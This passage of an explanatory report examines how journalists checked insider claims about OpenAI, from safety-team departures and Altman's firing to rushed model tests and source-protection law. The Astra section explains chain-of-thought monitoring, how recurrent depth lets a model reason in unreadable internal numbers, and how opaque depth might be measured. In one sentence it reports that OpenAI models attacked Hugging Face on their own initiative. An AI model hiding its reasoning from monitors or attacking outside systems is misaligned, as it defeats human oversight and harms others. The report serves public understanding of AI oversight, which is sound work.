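Readers could check part of this count because Goldman named eight people who had left after Sutskever and Leike. If the total includes those two, the story identified ten of the fourteen. One of the eight was Schulman, whom OpenAI had put in charge of alignment in May. A company spokesperson did not dispute the numbers and said OpenAI was proud of its safety record.

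The total still depends on one former employee's judgement of who counted as AGI safety staff. Kokotajlo had quit in April, so he must have learned of later exits from other people or public announcements. Goldman gave no departure rate for the rest of OpenAI, which would have shown whether safety researchers were leaving unusually fast. Not every departure was a protest, as Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had let go of two members of the Superalignment team, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, earlier that year. Kokotajlo also acknowledged that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

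He also made a more serious allegation, that OpenAI discouraged staff from publishing research on the risks of AGI and that its communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what could be published. This is harder to check than the number of resignations, because outsiders can't see unpublished papers.

How much the departures matter depends partly on how dangerous one thinks AGI is. Goldman noted that prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun thought the safety community exaggerated the threat. But OpenAI had written in July 2023 that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, so by its own account it was losing people it needed.

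### What OpenAI changed

On 27 May 2024, six days after Fortune's compute story, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee with Altman as one of its leaders. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) linked the move to the anger over the dissolved team. At first the committee could only make recommendations. In September Altman left it, and it gained the authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). The resignations, the Vox stories, the Fortune story and the senators' letter all came within those few months, so it is impossible to say how much any one of them contributed to these changes in oversight.

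A power to delay launches does not give researchers more compute, and OpenAI's public answers in 2024 did not show that it had increased the compute available for work on superintelligence.

OpenAI continued to dissolve specialist teams. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that the company had broken up a seven-person group, created in September 2024 to promote its mission, and moved the members elsewhere. In 2024 Bloomberg had listed the Preparedness team, which studied catastrophic risks, among the safety groups that remained. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage, records that OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team in August 2026 and gave its duties to other groups.

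Some of this history came up in court in May 2026, when Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, she said she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would close the AGI Readiness team. She said staff could look for other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. She testified under oath and in her own name, but the reported part of her testimony didn't include a compute figure. The jury found for OpenAI in the case, which was about whether the company had betrayed its nonprofit origins.

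The four-year period ends in July 2027. OpenAI has far more compute now than it had in 2023, so a fifth of the 2023 amount is a small part of what it uses today. It may already have used that much on safety across the company without giving the subject any special priority. Only its internal allocation records would show whether it did, and how much went to the problem it named in the original promise.

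## How well did the press establish why OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman?

Most of Fortune's sources said the Superalignment team's decline began in November 2023, when Sutskever and three other directors dismissed Altman. The board explained the dismissal in one vague sentence. Within weeks reporters had a roughly accurate account of the reasons for it, but they relied on sources they couldn't name. Readers could do little to check the account until the people involved testified under oath in 2025 and 2026, and the trial ended without a ruling on whether Altman had misled the board.

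### 17 to 22 November 2023

On 16 November four of OpenAI's six directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) names the four as Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Toner worked at a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology.

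OpenAI announced the decision the next day, Friday. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that Brockman was leaving too, and that three others had followed, including the research director, Jakub Pachocki. Investors and staff spent the weekend trying to get Altman reinstated. On Sunday the board refused, and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. It said Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company, but gave no example. Microsoft, which had pledged $13 billion to OpenAI, said late that night that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there.

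*OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023) reported that 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter to the board by the end of Monday. They threatened to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman, a credible threat because Microsoft had promised them all jobs. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who had just said he regretted his part in the dismissal, also signed. By 22 November Altman was back as chief executive, and Fortune (2023) reported that D'Angelo was the only member of the old board to stay on.

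The letter shows how badly the staff wanted Altman back. Many of them also held equity that would have lost much of its value if the company had broken up. The letter is poor evidence of why the board fired him, because the directors had not told the staff their reasons.

### The first explanations

Since the directors gave no examples, reporters turned to people who would talk, who gave different explanations. One explanation was a dispute over safety. On 20 November Fortune (2023), citing anonymous sources who had spoken to Bloomberg, reported that Altman and Sutskever disagreed about how fast to commercialise AI and how to limit the harm it might do. The disagreement had supposedly come to a head at OpenAI's first developer conference earlier that month. A few other reports linked the firing to a research advance called Q*.

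Some outlets portrayed the firing as a power struggle. SiliconANGLE used "AI coup" in a headline on the first day, and Oreskovic (2023) wrote of a "boardroom coup" on the second, in *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup*. "Coup" was a loaded word, since the directors had only used a power that the nonprofit's structure gave them. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley later testified that the directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were also using it, in calls to employees about an "evil coup".

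Another explanation involved a paper Toner published in October 2023, which implied some criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Charles Duhigg reported in the New Yorker at the start of December that Altman had then approached directors one at a time about replacing her. When the directors discussed these conversations with each other, some felt he had misrepresented them as supporting the idea. This gave readers, two weeks after the firing, a concrete example of what the board might have meant by "not consistently candid", though it came from unnamed sources and covered a single episode.

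On 8 March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which the new board had hired, and declared its full confidence in Altman and Brockman. WilmerHale had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The summary attributed the firing to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. WilmerHale also concluded that the old directors hadn't realised the dismissal would destabilise the company and hadn't let Altman respond to their concerns (Gerut, 2024, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*). But the summary didn't include what Altman had said to whom, so readers couldn't tell whether the directors had good reason to stop trusting him.

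The press gradually reported more of the board's reasons. The New York Times reported in March 2024 that the board had acted partly on criticism from Murati, and Fortune (2024) repeated this when she resigned in September. In May 2024 Toner gave her own account on the podcast *The TED AI Show*, saying the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

### The fuller record

The most detailed press account came sixteen months after the firing. On 28 March 2025 the Wall Street Journal published an excerpt from *The Optimist*, a book about Altman by its reporter Keach Hagey, who had interviewed dozens of insiders. Hagey described a series of false or incomplete statements by Altman, and a file of evidence that Sutskever had compiled largely from Murati's screenshots.

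Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12* went through the excerpt point by point. Hagey reported that Altman had come to own OpenAI's investment fund without telling the directors. Altman said the arrangement was temporary and made for tax reasons. Hagey also reported that he had told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board, though McCauley had never said so. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, published two months later, likewise traced the firing to complaints from Sutskever and Murati.

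Even so, readers of the excerpt could come away with different explanations for the firing. Hagey opened with a dinner at which the investor Peter Thiel warned Altman that AI safety advocates would destroy OpenAI, and Mowshowitz complained that many people wouldn't read far enough to learn that this had nothing to do with the dismissal. Al-Sibai, in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, put power struggles first among the causes, while Mowshowitz blamed ordinary misconduct by a chief executive. Mowshowitz is an open critic of Altman, and his summary of the facts is more useful than his verdict.

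In later testimony, Sutskever confirmed one part of Hagey's story and disputed another. On 1 October 2025, lawyers in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI questioned him in a deposition, an interview under oath before trial. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows them reading him sentences from her article. He testified that he had never spoken to her for it, so she had worked from other people's accounts. Hagey had written that he had been waiting for a moment when the balance of the board would let him replace Altman. He confirmed this and added that he had been considering it for at least a year. She had also written that the staff revolt astounded him because he had expected employees to cheer. He replied that he hadn't expected them to feel strongly either way.

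The New Yorker returned to the subject on 6 April 2026 with the investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that produced the 1% to 2% compute figure. The article ran to 16,000 words, according to *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), and Farrow said it took a year and a half and more than 100 interviews. Its main contribution on the firing was Sutskever's memos and Amodei's notes. *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (Semafor, 2026) quotes the reporters' description of the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

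These accounts corroborate one another less than their number suggests. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, so a story based on the memo and a story based on Murati's recollections would have the same source. Amodei's notes are more independent because he wrote them while still at OpenAI, years before Sutskever assembled his file, but Amodei now runs OpenAI's main rival.

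The trial gave the public its first chance to hear most of these people under oath. Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying its nonprofit mission. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described how his lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of evidence, the nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Their role was advisory, but the judge adopted their finding and dismissed the case. Michigan Public (2026) pointed out that this finding let the jury avoid the questions at the heart of the case. The verdict therefore does not settle whether Altman misled the directors.

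### The main allegations

Each of the main allegations reached the press before anyone publicly swore to it.

| Allegation | In the press | Sworn testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever and Murati complained about Altman to directors | Sutskever's role in November 2023, Murati's in March 2024 | Sutskever in October 2025; Murati's deposition, played in court in May 2026 |
| Altman misreported a director's view on removing Toner | December 2023 | McCauley's deposition, played in May 2026 |
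| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without safety approval, and Altman did not tell the directors | The test in June 2024, Altman's silence in March 2025 | Trial testimony in May 2026 |
| Altman wrongly told Murati that lawyers had cleared a model to skip a safety review | March 2025 | Sutskever, second-hand, in October 2025; Murati, first-hand, in May 2026 |

The last allegation concerns whether GPT-4 Turbo needed approval from the safety board that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft to review models before release. According to Hagey, Altman told Murati that the legal department had said it didn't, and Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, denied having said so. Sutskever put the episode in his memo under a heading about lying. In his deposition he conceded that he had never asked Kwon, and that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed it.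 He said the episode had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

Murati had that knowledge. According to Futurism, she testified that Altman had incorrectly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. This is much better evidence than Sutskever's, but it covers only what Altman told her. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the court that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, but Sutskever could not confirm this. Murati's account is also consistent with an honest misunderstanding between Altman and Kwon.

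Hagey reported a similar case that is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4, but Toner checked and found that it had approved only one. A reporter who obtained the approval records could have settled the matter, much as Piper did with the contracts.

Before OpenAI and Microsoft released GPT-4 widely, Microsoft tested it on Bing users in India without the joint board's approval. Kokotajlo described the test to the New York Times in June 2024, and Microsoft at first disputed his account. Altman is accused more narrowly of letting the test go ahead and not telling the directors that it had broken the rules. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the test among the red flags that led to the firing.

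The complaints from Murati and Sutskever are the best documented. Murati wrote hers down on 30 September 2022, more than a year before the firing, and apparently gave the document to Altman. She wrote that "constant panic" over projects and people caused chaos, and asked him to bring concerns to her directly so that she wouldn't have to hear them from others. In a 52-page memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of turning his executives against each other. He also repeated claims that Altman had lost an earlier job, running the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, and he had not checked it with Lightcap. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to the people he named, he said it hadn't occurred to him.

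Murati's testimony supports both Altman's critics and his defenders. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports her saying that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he was at times deceptive. Yet she had wanted him to stay as chief executive because she feared the company would fall apart. She also called her concerns "completely management related", which Altman's defenders can cite against the idea that he was dangerous. Toner criticized Murati's change of sides that weekend, testifying that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind".

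Altman rejected the description of him as dishonest on the witness stand on 12 May, as quoted in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Asked whether he had misled people in business, he answered, "I do not think so," according to DW. He also testified that he had disclosed his conflicts of interest and stayed out of decisions where they arose. A general denial is a reasonable response to a general charge, but it does not address the particular episodes. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause", which made the board's case hard to report. Any one of the episodes could be an error or a misunderstanding, so a newsroom had to establish several of them before they showed a meaningful pattern.

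### Safety or trust

The early account that the firing arose from a quarrel over how fast to sell AI has held up badly. WilmerHale, working for OpenAI, rejected it, and Mowshowitz, on the opposing side, calls it a false narrative that Altman's allies spread. The two sides agree on little else, but both say the directors fired Altman because they no longer believed him.

Safety still played some part in the firing. Three of the episodes that made the directors distrust Altman concerned safety reviews. In Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. While the directors were resisting pressure from the staff, Murati texted Altman that the directors didn't care if everyone quit and just didn't want his "hand on agi". A board that believes it is overseeing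 a dangerous technology has more reason than most to dismiss a chief executive whose statements it can't rely on. The first reports wrongly described a disagreement about product launches, but they were right that the directors were worried about what Altman might do with AGI.

### Why it took so long

The directors kept quiet, according to Hagey largely because naming Murati would have exposed her to Altman, so they had to defend their decision without their best evidence. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he "never got clarity" about the lack of candour, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Hagey also reported that the directors had not told Murati why they were firing Altman. But Field quotes a text in which Murati told Altman early on the Monday that they had "walked me through all the reasons". They may have given her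 their reasons only after the firing had gone wrong over the weekend.

There was also very little to leak. The exit agreements Piper reported on had gone to many departing employees, but Sutskever sent his memo to only three directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He left Altman out because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions with the directors, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". These precautions may have protected the plan, but they also left few people with anything to show a reporter when the public demanded an explanation.

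Legal risk gave everyone another reason for caution. Publicly saying that a named executive lied can lead to a libel suit, and much of the directors' evidence was second-hand. Altman also raised the possibility, in a text to Murati, that the directors were preparing "crazy lawsuits" against him. Former employees who knew parts of the story faced OpenAI's exit agreements until May 2024.

Most of the people who could talk had their own interests. Murati and Sutskever have both founded AI companies since leaving OpenAI. Shivon Zilis, a former director who testified that the board was extremely concerned that ChatGPT had been released without any communication with the board, works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. OpenAI's lawyers suggested in the deposition that Toner had ties to Anthropic through a funder she had once worked with. On the weekend after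 the firing, the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, and Sutskever recalled that Toner was the most supportive of it. This helps Altman's side, but it is weak evidence of a motive for the firing, because the talks he described came after the vote and ended quickly. Sutskever also admitted that he had once supported removing Toner, which makes the story of Altman's campaign against her less one-sided.

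Sutskever is the hardest witness for Altman's defenders to dismiss. He told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, so he stood to lose a lot of money if his testimony damaged the company. He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

These people had to answer questions only because Musk, a wealthy competitor, chose to sue. His lawyers based some of their questions on Hagey's article and got sworn answers that no reporter could have demanded. Their power also had limits. In the deposition, Sutskever's lawyer instructed him not to reveal the size of his stake, which came out only at the trial. Sutskever also testified that he had written a similar memo criticising Brockman and sent it to the board. Sutskever's lawyers had a copy but had not handed it over because, they said, Musk's side had never asked for it.

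## Can reporters judge a technical claim about a model they cannot examine?

The disputes over Altman's firing were mostly about what one person had said to another, and witnesses could eventually be questioned about that under oath. Insiders also make claims about the models themselves, and a reporter who hears that an unreleased model can do something dangerous usually has no way to test the model. How well she can check the claim depends on what evidence would settle it and whether anyone outside the company can get that evidence.

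| What the insider claims | What would confirm it | Can a reporter get it? |
|---|---|---|
| A contract contains a certain clause | The contract | Yes, from anyone who received a copy |
| The company spent less on safety than it promised | Budget records, or several people who saw them | Sometimes, as with OpenAI's compute promise |
| The company rushed its safety tests | Accounts from several staff and outside testers | Usually for the dates, rarely for whether the tests were good enough |
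| A model has a dangerous ability, or hides its reasoning | Tests by somebody who can run the model | Only after release, or if the company admits outside testers |
| A technique will lead to disaster | Nothing yet | No |

The claims near the bottom frighten safety researchers most. One warning can also span several rows. In "They rushed the tests, so the model is unsafe," a reporter can check the claim about the schedule but probably not the one about the model.

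### Q*

On 22 November 2023, as Altman was returning to OpenAI, Reuters reported that before the board fired him, several of the company's researchers had sent it a letter warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity. Two unnamed sources described the letter and said it was among the board's reasons for firing him. The discovery was linked to a project called Q*, which could solve mathematical problems at the level of a schoolchild. This was notable because the language models of the time were bad at problems with a single right answer. The Information, a technology news site, reported the same day that a breakthrough in mathematical problem-solving had excited some staff and alarmed others.

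Reuters disclosed that it had not seen the letter, that the staff who wrote it had not replied, and that it could not verify what Q* could do. It reported that Murati had acknowledged both the project and the letter in a message to staff. An OpenAI spokesperson said she had only alerted staff to press stories, without commenting on their accuracy. The Verge then quoted a person familiar with the matter who said the board had never received such a letter. The letter should have been the easiest part of the story to check, but no newsroom is known to have obtained it, so readers had to choose between unnamed sources who contradicted each other.

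The technical part has held up better. A week later Altman refused to discuss what he called an "unfortunate leak", which suggests that the story had some basis. In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry, and that September OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), now the company's chief scientist, writes that he saw the first results that convinced him such training would scale in mid-2023, and that he spent that night at the office thinking about how to alert people to what they meant. The timing fits the Q* stories, but he calls the project "RLSlow", and his account doesn't prove that the stories concerned the same work.

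The supposed link to the firing has held up less well, because WilmerHale and the directors themselves later blamed a loss of trust. The claim of a threat to humanity was a forecast. The researchers may have been extrapolating from how quickly the results were improving, which readers could not see. Solving school mathematics was not, by itself, evidence for or against the forecast.

### Nine days for GPT-4o

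Staff can say how long a company tested a model without showing a reporter the model. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed safety tests of GPT-4o, released that May, into a single week to meet a launch date. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported nine days, also from unnamed sources. The sources may have been counting different tests, but the difference hardly matters. OpenAI told the Post that it hadn't cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It defended the quality of the tests without disputing the reported schedule.

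In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on eight sources, that OpenAI had cut its testing from months to days. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months in. That detail is more useful than the number of days because it gives a reason to think that short tests miss things. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, thereby conceding that the testing periods had become shorter.

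Outside testers can also confirm a rushed schedule under their own names. Within days of the Financial Times story, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its findings on OpenAI's o3 and wrote that it had tested the model in a relatively short time. METR expected that more effort would have gotten better performance from the model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made a similar complaint about Astra in September 2026.

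Reporters got the schedules about right, but they could not establish whether nine days were enough. OpenAI's point about automation is fair, since a week of automated tests might find more than a month of manual ones. Only a comparison of what each method caught and missed would answer that. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024 after leading its AGI Readiness team, thought the problem went beyond journalism. In the farewell post that Meyer quoted, he listed the difficulty of verifying "safety levels" among the things that encourage AI companies to cut corners.

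### What The Information reported about Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released its Astra model, The Information reported that the company had built it with a technique called recurrent depth.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each processing the output of the one before, to produce the next word or piece of a word. It can do only a limited amount of calculation in one pass, so for harder problems it writes down intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, and reads them back as it goes. People can read these steps too, so companies search them for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this monitoring a unique opportunity for safety but warned that it might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect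 it.

A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs the text through the same layers more than once before it produces the next word. Raschka, a writer on machine learning, gives the example of Nanbeige 4.2, a small public model that uses its 22 layers twice and so behaves roughly like a model with 44. Reusing the layers takes no extra storage but almost doubles the calculation. The extra calculation consists of numbers that nobody can read as text, and the more of a problem the model works out this way, the less it needs to write down.

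The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* relied on one unnamed person "with knowledge of Astra's development", according to *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). "Neuralese" is researchers' word for reasoning that a model does entirely in its own internal numbers. The Information's article was more careful than many of the reactions to it. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a long commentary on the affair, quotes a passage saying that the limitation "isn't necessarily a significant issue with Astra", and that people inside OpenAI and elsewhere feared what would happen if developers took the technique further. But The Information requires a subscription, and some of the people arguing about the story may have seen only the headline and summary.

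Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control, wrote that the news might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. They were alarmed because in July several OpenAI models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative, and investigators, including Greenblatt, had relied heavily on the models' written reasoning to work out what happened.

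### OpenAI's reply and the system card

Pachocki answered within about four hours. He said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", and that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth is how long a chain of calculation the model can do before it has to write something. He did not deny that Astra used recurrence. Several researchers who had feared much worse calmed down, and one, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, called the clarification "great news".

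His figure was informative, but nobody outside OpenAI could check it. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so he had compared one unpublished number with another. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent...*, an outside analysis, had to guess from his post that Astra makes three or four loops. It also raised the possibility, which his answer did not rule out, that OpenAI might have trained the model to use many loops and then set the number low for release, in which case it could easily raise the number later.

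OpenAI disclosed more on 3 September in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release. It wrote that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The document also included results from the AI Security Institute, which had measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing any steps, expressed as time. Astra reached 30.9 minutes, more than eight times Sol's 3.6. The institute cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure, and that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. It made no claim about how monitorable the model was overall.

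That confirmed the effect The Information had described, but not the cause. Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI and the first author of the 2025 paper, attributed the decline to the model's greater intelligence and not to "architecture changes", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. OpenAI disputed The Information's reporting and said that Astra did write out its reasoning less often, but that this wasn't intentional (Mills, *AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* described the cause as unclear, but the public evidence as consistent with a deeper design being a significant factor. In November, a study by OpenAI researchers, including Pachocki, found that both a better grasp of text from early training and "some architectural changes" improve a model's ability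 to reason without written steps (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). This makes The Information's explanation more plausible in general, but doesn't show how much recurrence contributed to Astra's decline.

Three months on, it is close to settled that Astra uses some recurrence, since OpenAI researchers defended the design by saying they had limited the recurrence. However, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra on 5 December as "reportedly" a looped transformer. OpenAI has confirmed that the model is harder to monitor, but whether recurrence is much of the reason remains open. The fear that AI companies will race to hide more reasoning is a forecast.

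Raschka also found a flaw in the wording. The Information had written that the technique "obscures some or all of the AI's reasoning", but he pointed out that reusing layers does not by itself suppress anything a model writes. It may let the model write less, but a larger ordinary model could also write less. Raschka, who had no access to Astra either, thought the reporter might have misunderstood the method or meant a different one.

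### Experts who can't look inside

A newsroom that can't test a model can, among other things, put a specialist on the story, and that helped here. Hashim, whose publication covers little besides AI, worked out that Pachocki's "factor of two", if true, would mean that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning. A general reporter might have printed the phrase without explaining it.

An internal description of Astra's design would have been better evidence, because it could have settled the number of loops, as the contracts Piper obtained settled the wording of OpenAI's exit terms. But few people see a model's design, and a source who handed over such a document might risk being fired, since OpenAI fired people after the Astra story.

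Reporters who cannot examine a model can still consult outside experts. In *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, Kahn (2026) quoted Adler, Kokotajlo and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank. Their remarks explain why the technique matters, and several of the experts Kahn consulted said they worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. None of these comments is evidence about how the model works. If a reporter asks five experts to respond to one anonymous claim, she still has only one source for the claim.

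Experts also have stakes in these disputes. Pachocki knew more about Astra than anyone quoted against him, but he was two days from launching it. As Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, he had also co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. Adler and Kokotajlo now run organisations concerned with the dangers of AI. A critic who wants access to a model generally has to get it from the company. When Brundage left OpenAI, it offered him funding, computing credits and early use of its models for his independent work. He told readers he hadn't decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence or the appearance of it.

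Dean Ball, a policy writer who had joined OpenAI, complained that everyone was arguing on social media with "almost no ground-truth information". He compared this to having to guess at public companies' accounts in a world without audits. He proposed legislation that would let independent experts examine AI companies' designs and report what they find to the government and the public. The proposal is more credible from him than it would be from a rival because his employer would be among the companies examined.

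Redwood Research's proposal is narrower and would help reporters sooner. It wants each company to publish its model's depth, counted as the longest chain of basic calculations between one piece of readable text and the next. For an ordinary model this comes to roughly

layers × (4 × log₂ of the model's width + log₂ of the text's length + 17),

with each logarithm rounded up. Width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each piece of text. Take an invented model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of about a million pieces. The logarithms are 12 and 20, so each layer counts for 85 steps and the model has a depth of 5,100. Running all the layers twice gives 10,200, which is unremarkable, since Redwood puts the deepest public models of the current kind at about 17,000. Running them 64 times, as one experimental model has done, gives 326,400.

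With that number for Astra, a reporter could have told her readers on the first day whether the source was describing a modest change or an alarming one. She still would not have known how much the model conceals, which Redwood says companies should measure separately. She would also have had to trust the company's number unless an auditor had checked the design.

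## What protects a source who talks to a reporter, and where does the protection end?

On 1 October 2026, a month after The Information's story about Astra, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. The company had searched for a leak without the reporter's help. An insider who talks to the press relies on two separate protections, the reporter's right to keep the source's name secret and the source's own right not to be punished. Some American courts enforce the reporter's right quite firmly. But if a company identifies the source on its own, the law usually lets it fire that person.

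### When a court wants the name

Reporter's privilege is a journalist's legal right, where it exists, to refuse to name a source. The Supreme Court considered it in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972). Paul Branzburg, a Kentucky newspaper reporter, had watched two people make hashish and promised not to identify them in his article. A grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges, ordered him to testify. Five of the nine justices held that the First Amendment gave him no right to refuse, but one of the five, Lewis Powell, added that courts should weigh press freedom against the need for the testimony in each case. Many lower federal courts have since relied on his opinion to recognize a limited privilege, which usually protects reporters better in civil lawsuits than in criminal investigations.

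About 40 states go further and have a shield law, a statute that grants reporter's privilege. California's matters most here because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based there. It stops judges from holding journalists in contempt, which can mean fines or jail, for refusing to reveal a source or unpublished material. But a criminal defendant who needs the information for a fair trial can sometimes get it, and a newsroom that is being sued may face other penalties for refusing.

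Apple ran into this law after websites published details of one of its unreleased products in 2004. It sued the unknown leakers and tried to get their names from one site's email provider, arguing that the details were a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes steps to protect. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), a California appeals court blocked the demand and held that the people running the sites counted as journalists. The judges also noted that Apple had not yet questioned its own employees under oath. A shield law can therefore lead a company to question its staff instead, and a source has much less protection from an employer's questions.

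There is no federal shield law. The House passed a bill to create one, the PRESS Act, in January 2024, but the Senate did not. Federal courts generally apply federal rules on privilege when a case rests on federal law, so a company that sued under the federal trade secrets statute over a leak might avoid California's stronger protection.

Catherine Herridge's case shows how little the federal privilege may protect sources. In 2017 Herridge, then at Fox News, reported on an FBI investigation of Yanping Chen, a scientist who ran an online university. Chen, who was never charged, sued the government for mishandling information about her and subpoenaed Herridge to find out who her sources were. A judge ordered Herridge to name them and fined her $800 a day when she refused. *Journalists Could Be Forced to Out Their Sources* (Stern, 2026) reports that an August 2026 order returned the $14,400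 she had paid and paused the fine while she asked the Supreme Court to hear her case. The Court could decide whether to take the case as soon as December. If it declines, the fines will resume, and the judge could also send her to jail.

Stern, who works for the Freedom of the Press Foundation, a group that campaigns for journalists, argues that leaving the ruling in place would make it easy for private litigants to expose sources. Chen is a private litigant, as an AI company would be. In civil cases, federal courts in Washington can order a reporter to name a source if the name is central to the lawsuit and the person suing has tried other reasonable ways to find it. A leak lawsuit could meet the first condition almost by definition, since its purpose is to find the leaker. Herridge has so far protected her sources by refusing to comply, and an insider in the same position would depend on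 her reporter's willingness to accept the consequences of refusing.

### When the records belong to someone else

An investigator can also seek a reporter's records from a technology company instead of from the reporter. The Trump administration did this in a leak investigation after a news organisation described a top-secret military operation. A federal judge ordered LinkedIn to hand over records of several journalists' communications. According to *Appeals court limits order for LinkedIn to disclose journalists' communications* (Kunzelman, 2026), the order covered 18 months in which the journalists had worked on nearly 1,000 stories, and would have exposed every confidential source they had contacted on the site.

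On 10 November 2026 three judges of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, unanimously ruled that the order was too broad. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson wrote that seizing reporters' records wholesale would harm democracy. But the judges refused LinkedIn's request to cancel the order and instead told the lower court to narrow it.

The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court blocks broad demand for journalist records in leak investigation* (2026) quotes the group's president, Bruce Brown, calling the ruling "a big deal". The ruling most helps sources unrelated to the leak. The government may still learn who leaked the military story, since a narrower order could seek that information. The ruling doesn't bind courts in California, and the judges weighed national security, which would not be at stake in most complaints about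 an AI company. But an insider whose warning involved classified work, or a model's ability to break codes or build weapons, could face a similar investigation.

### Why whistleblower laws leave out the press

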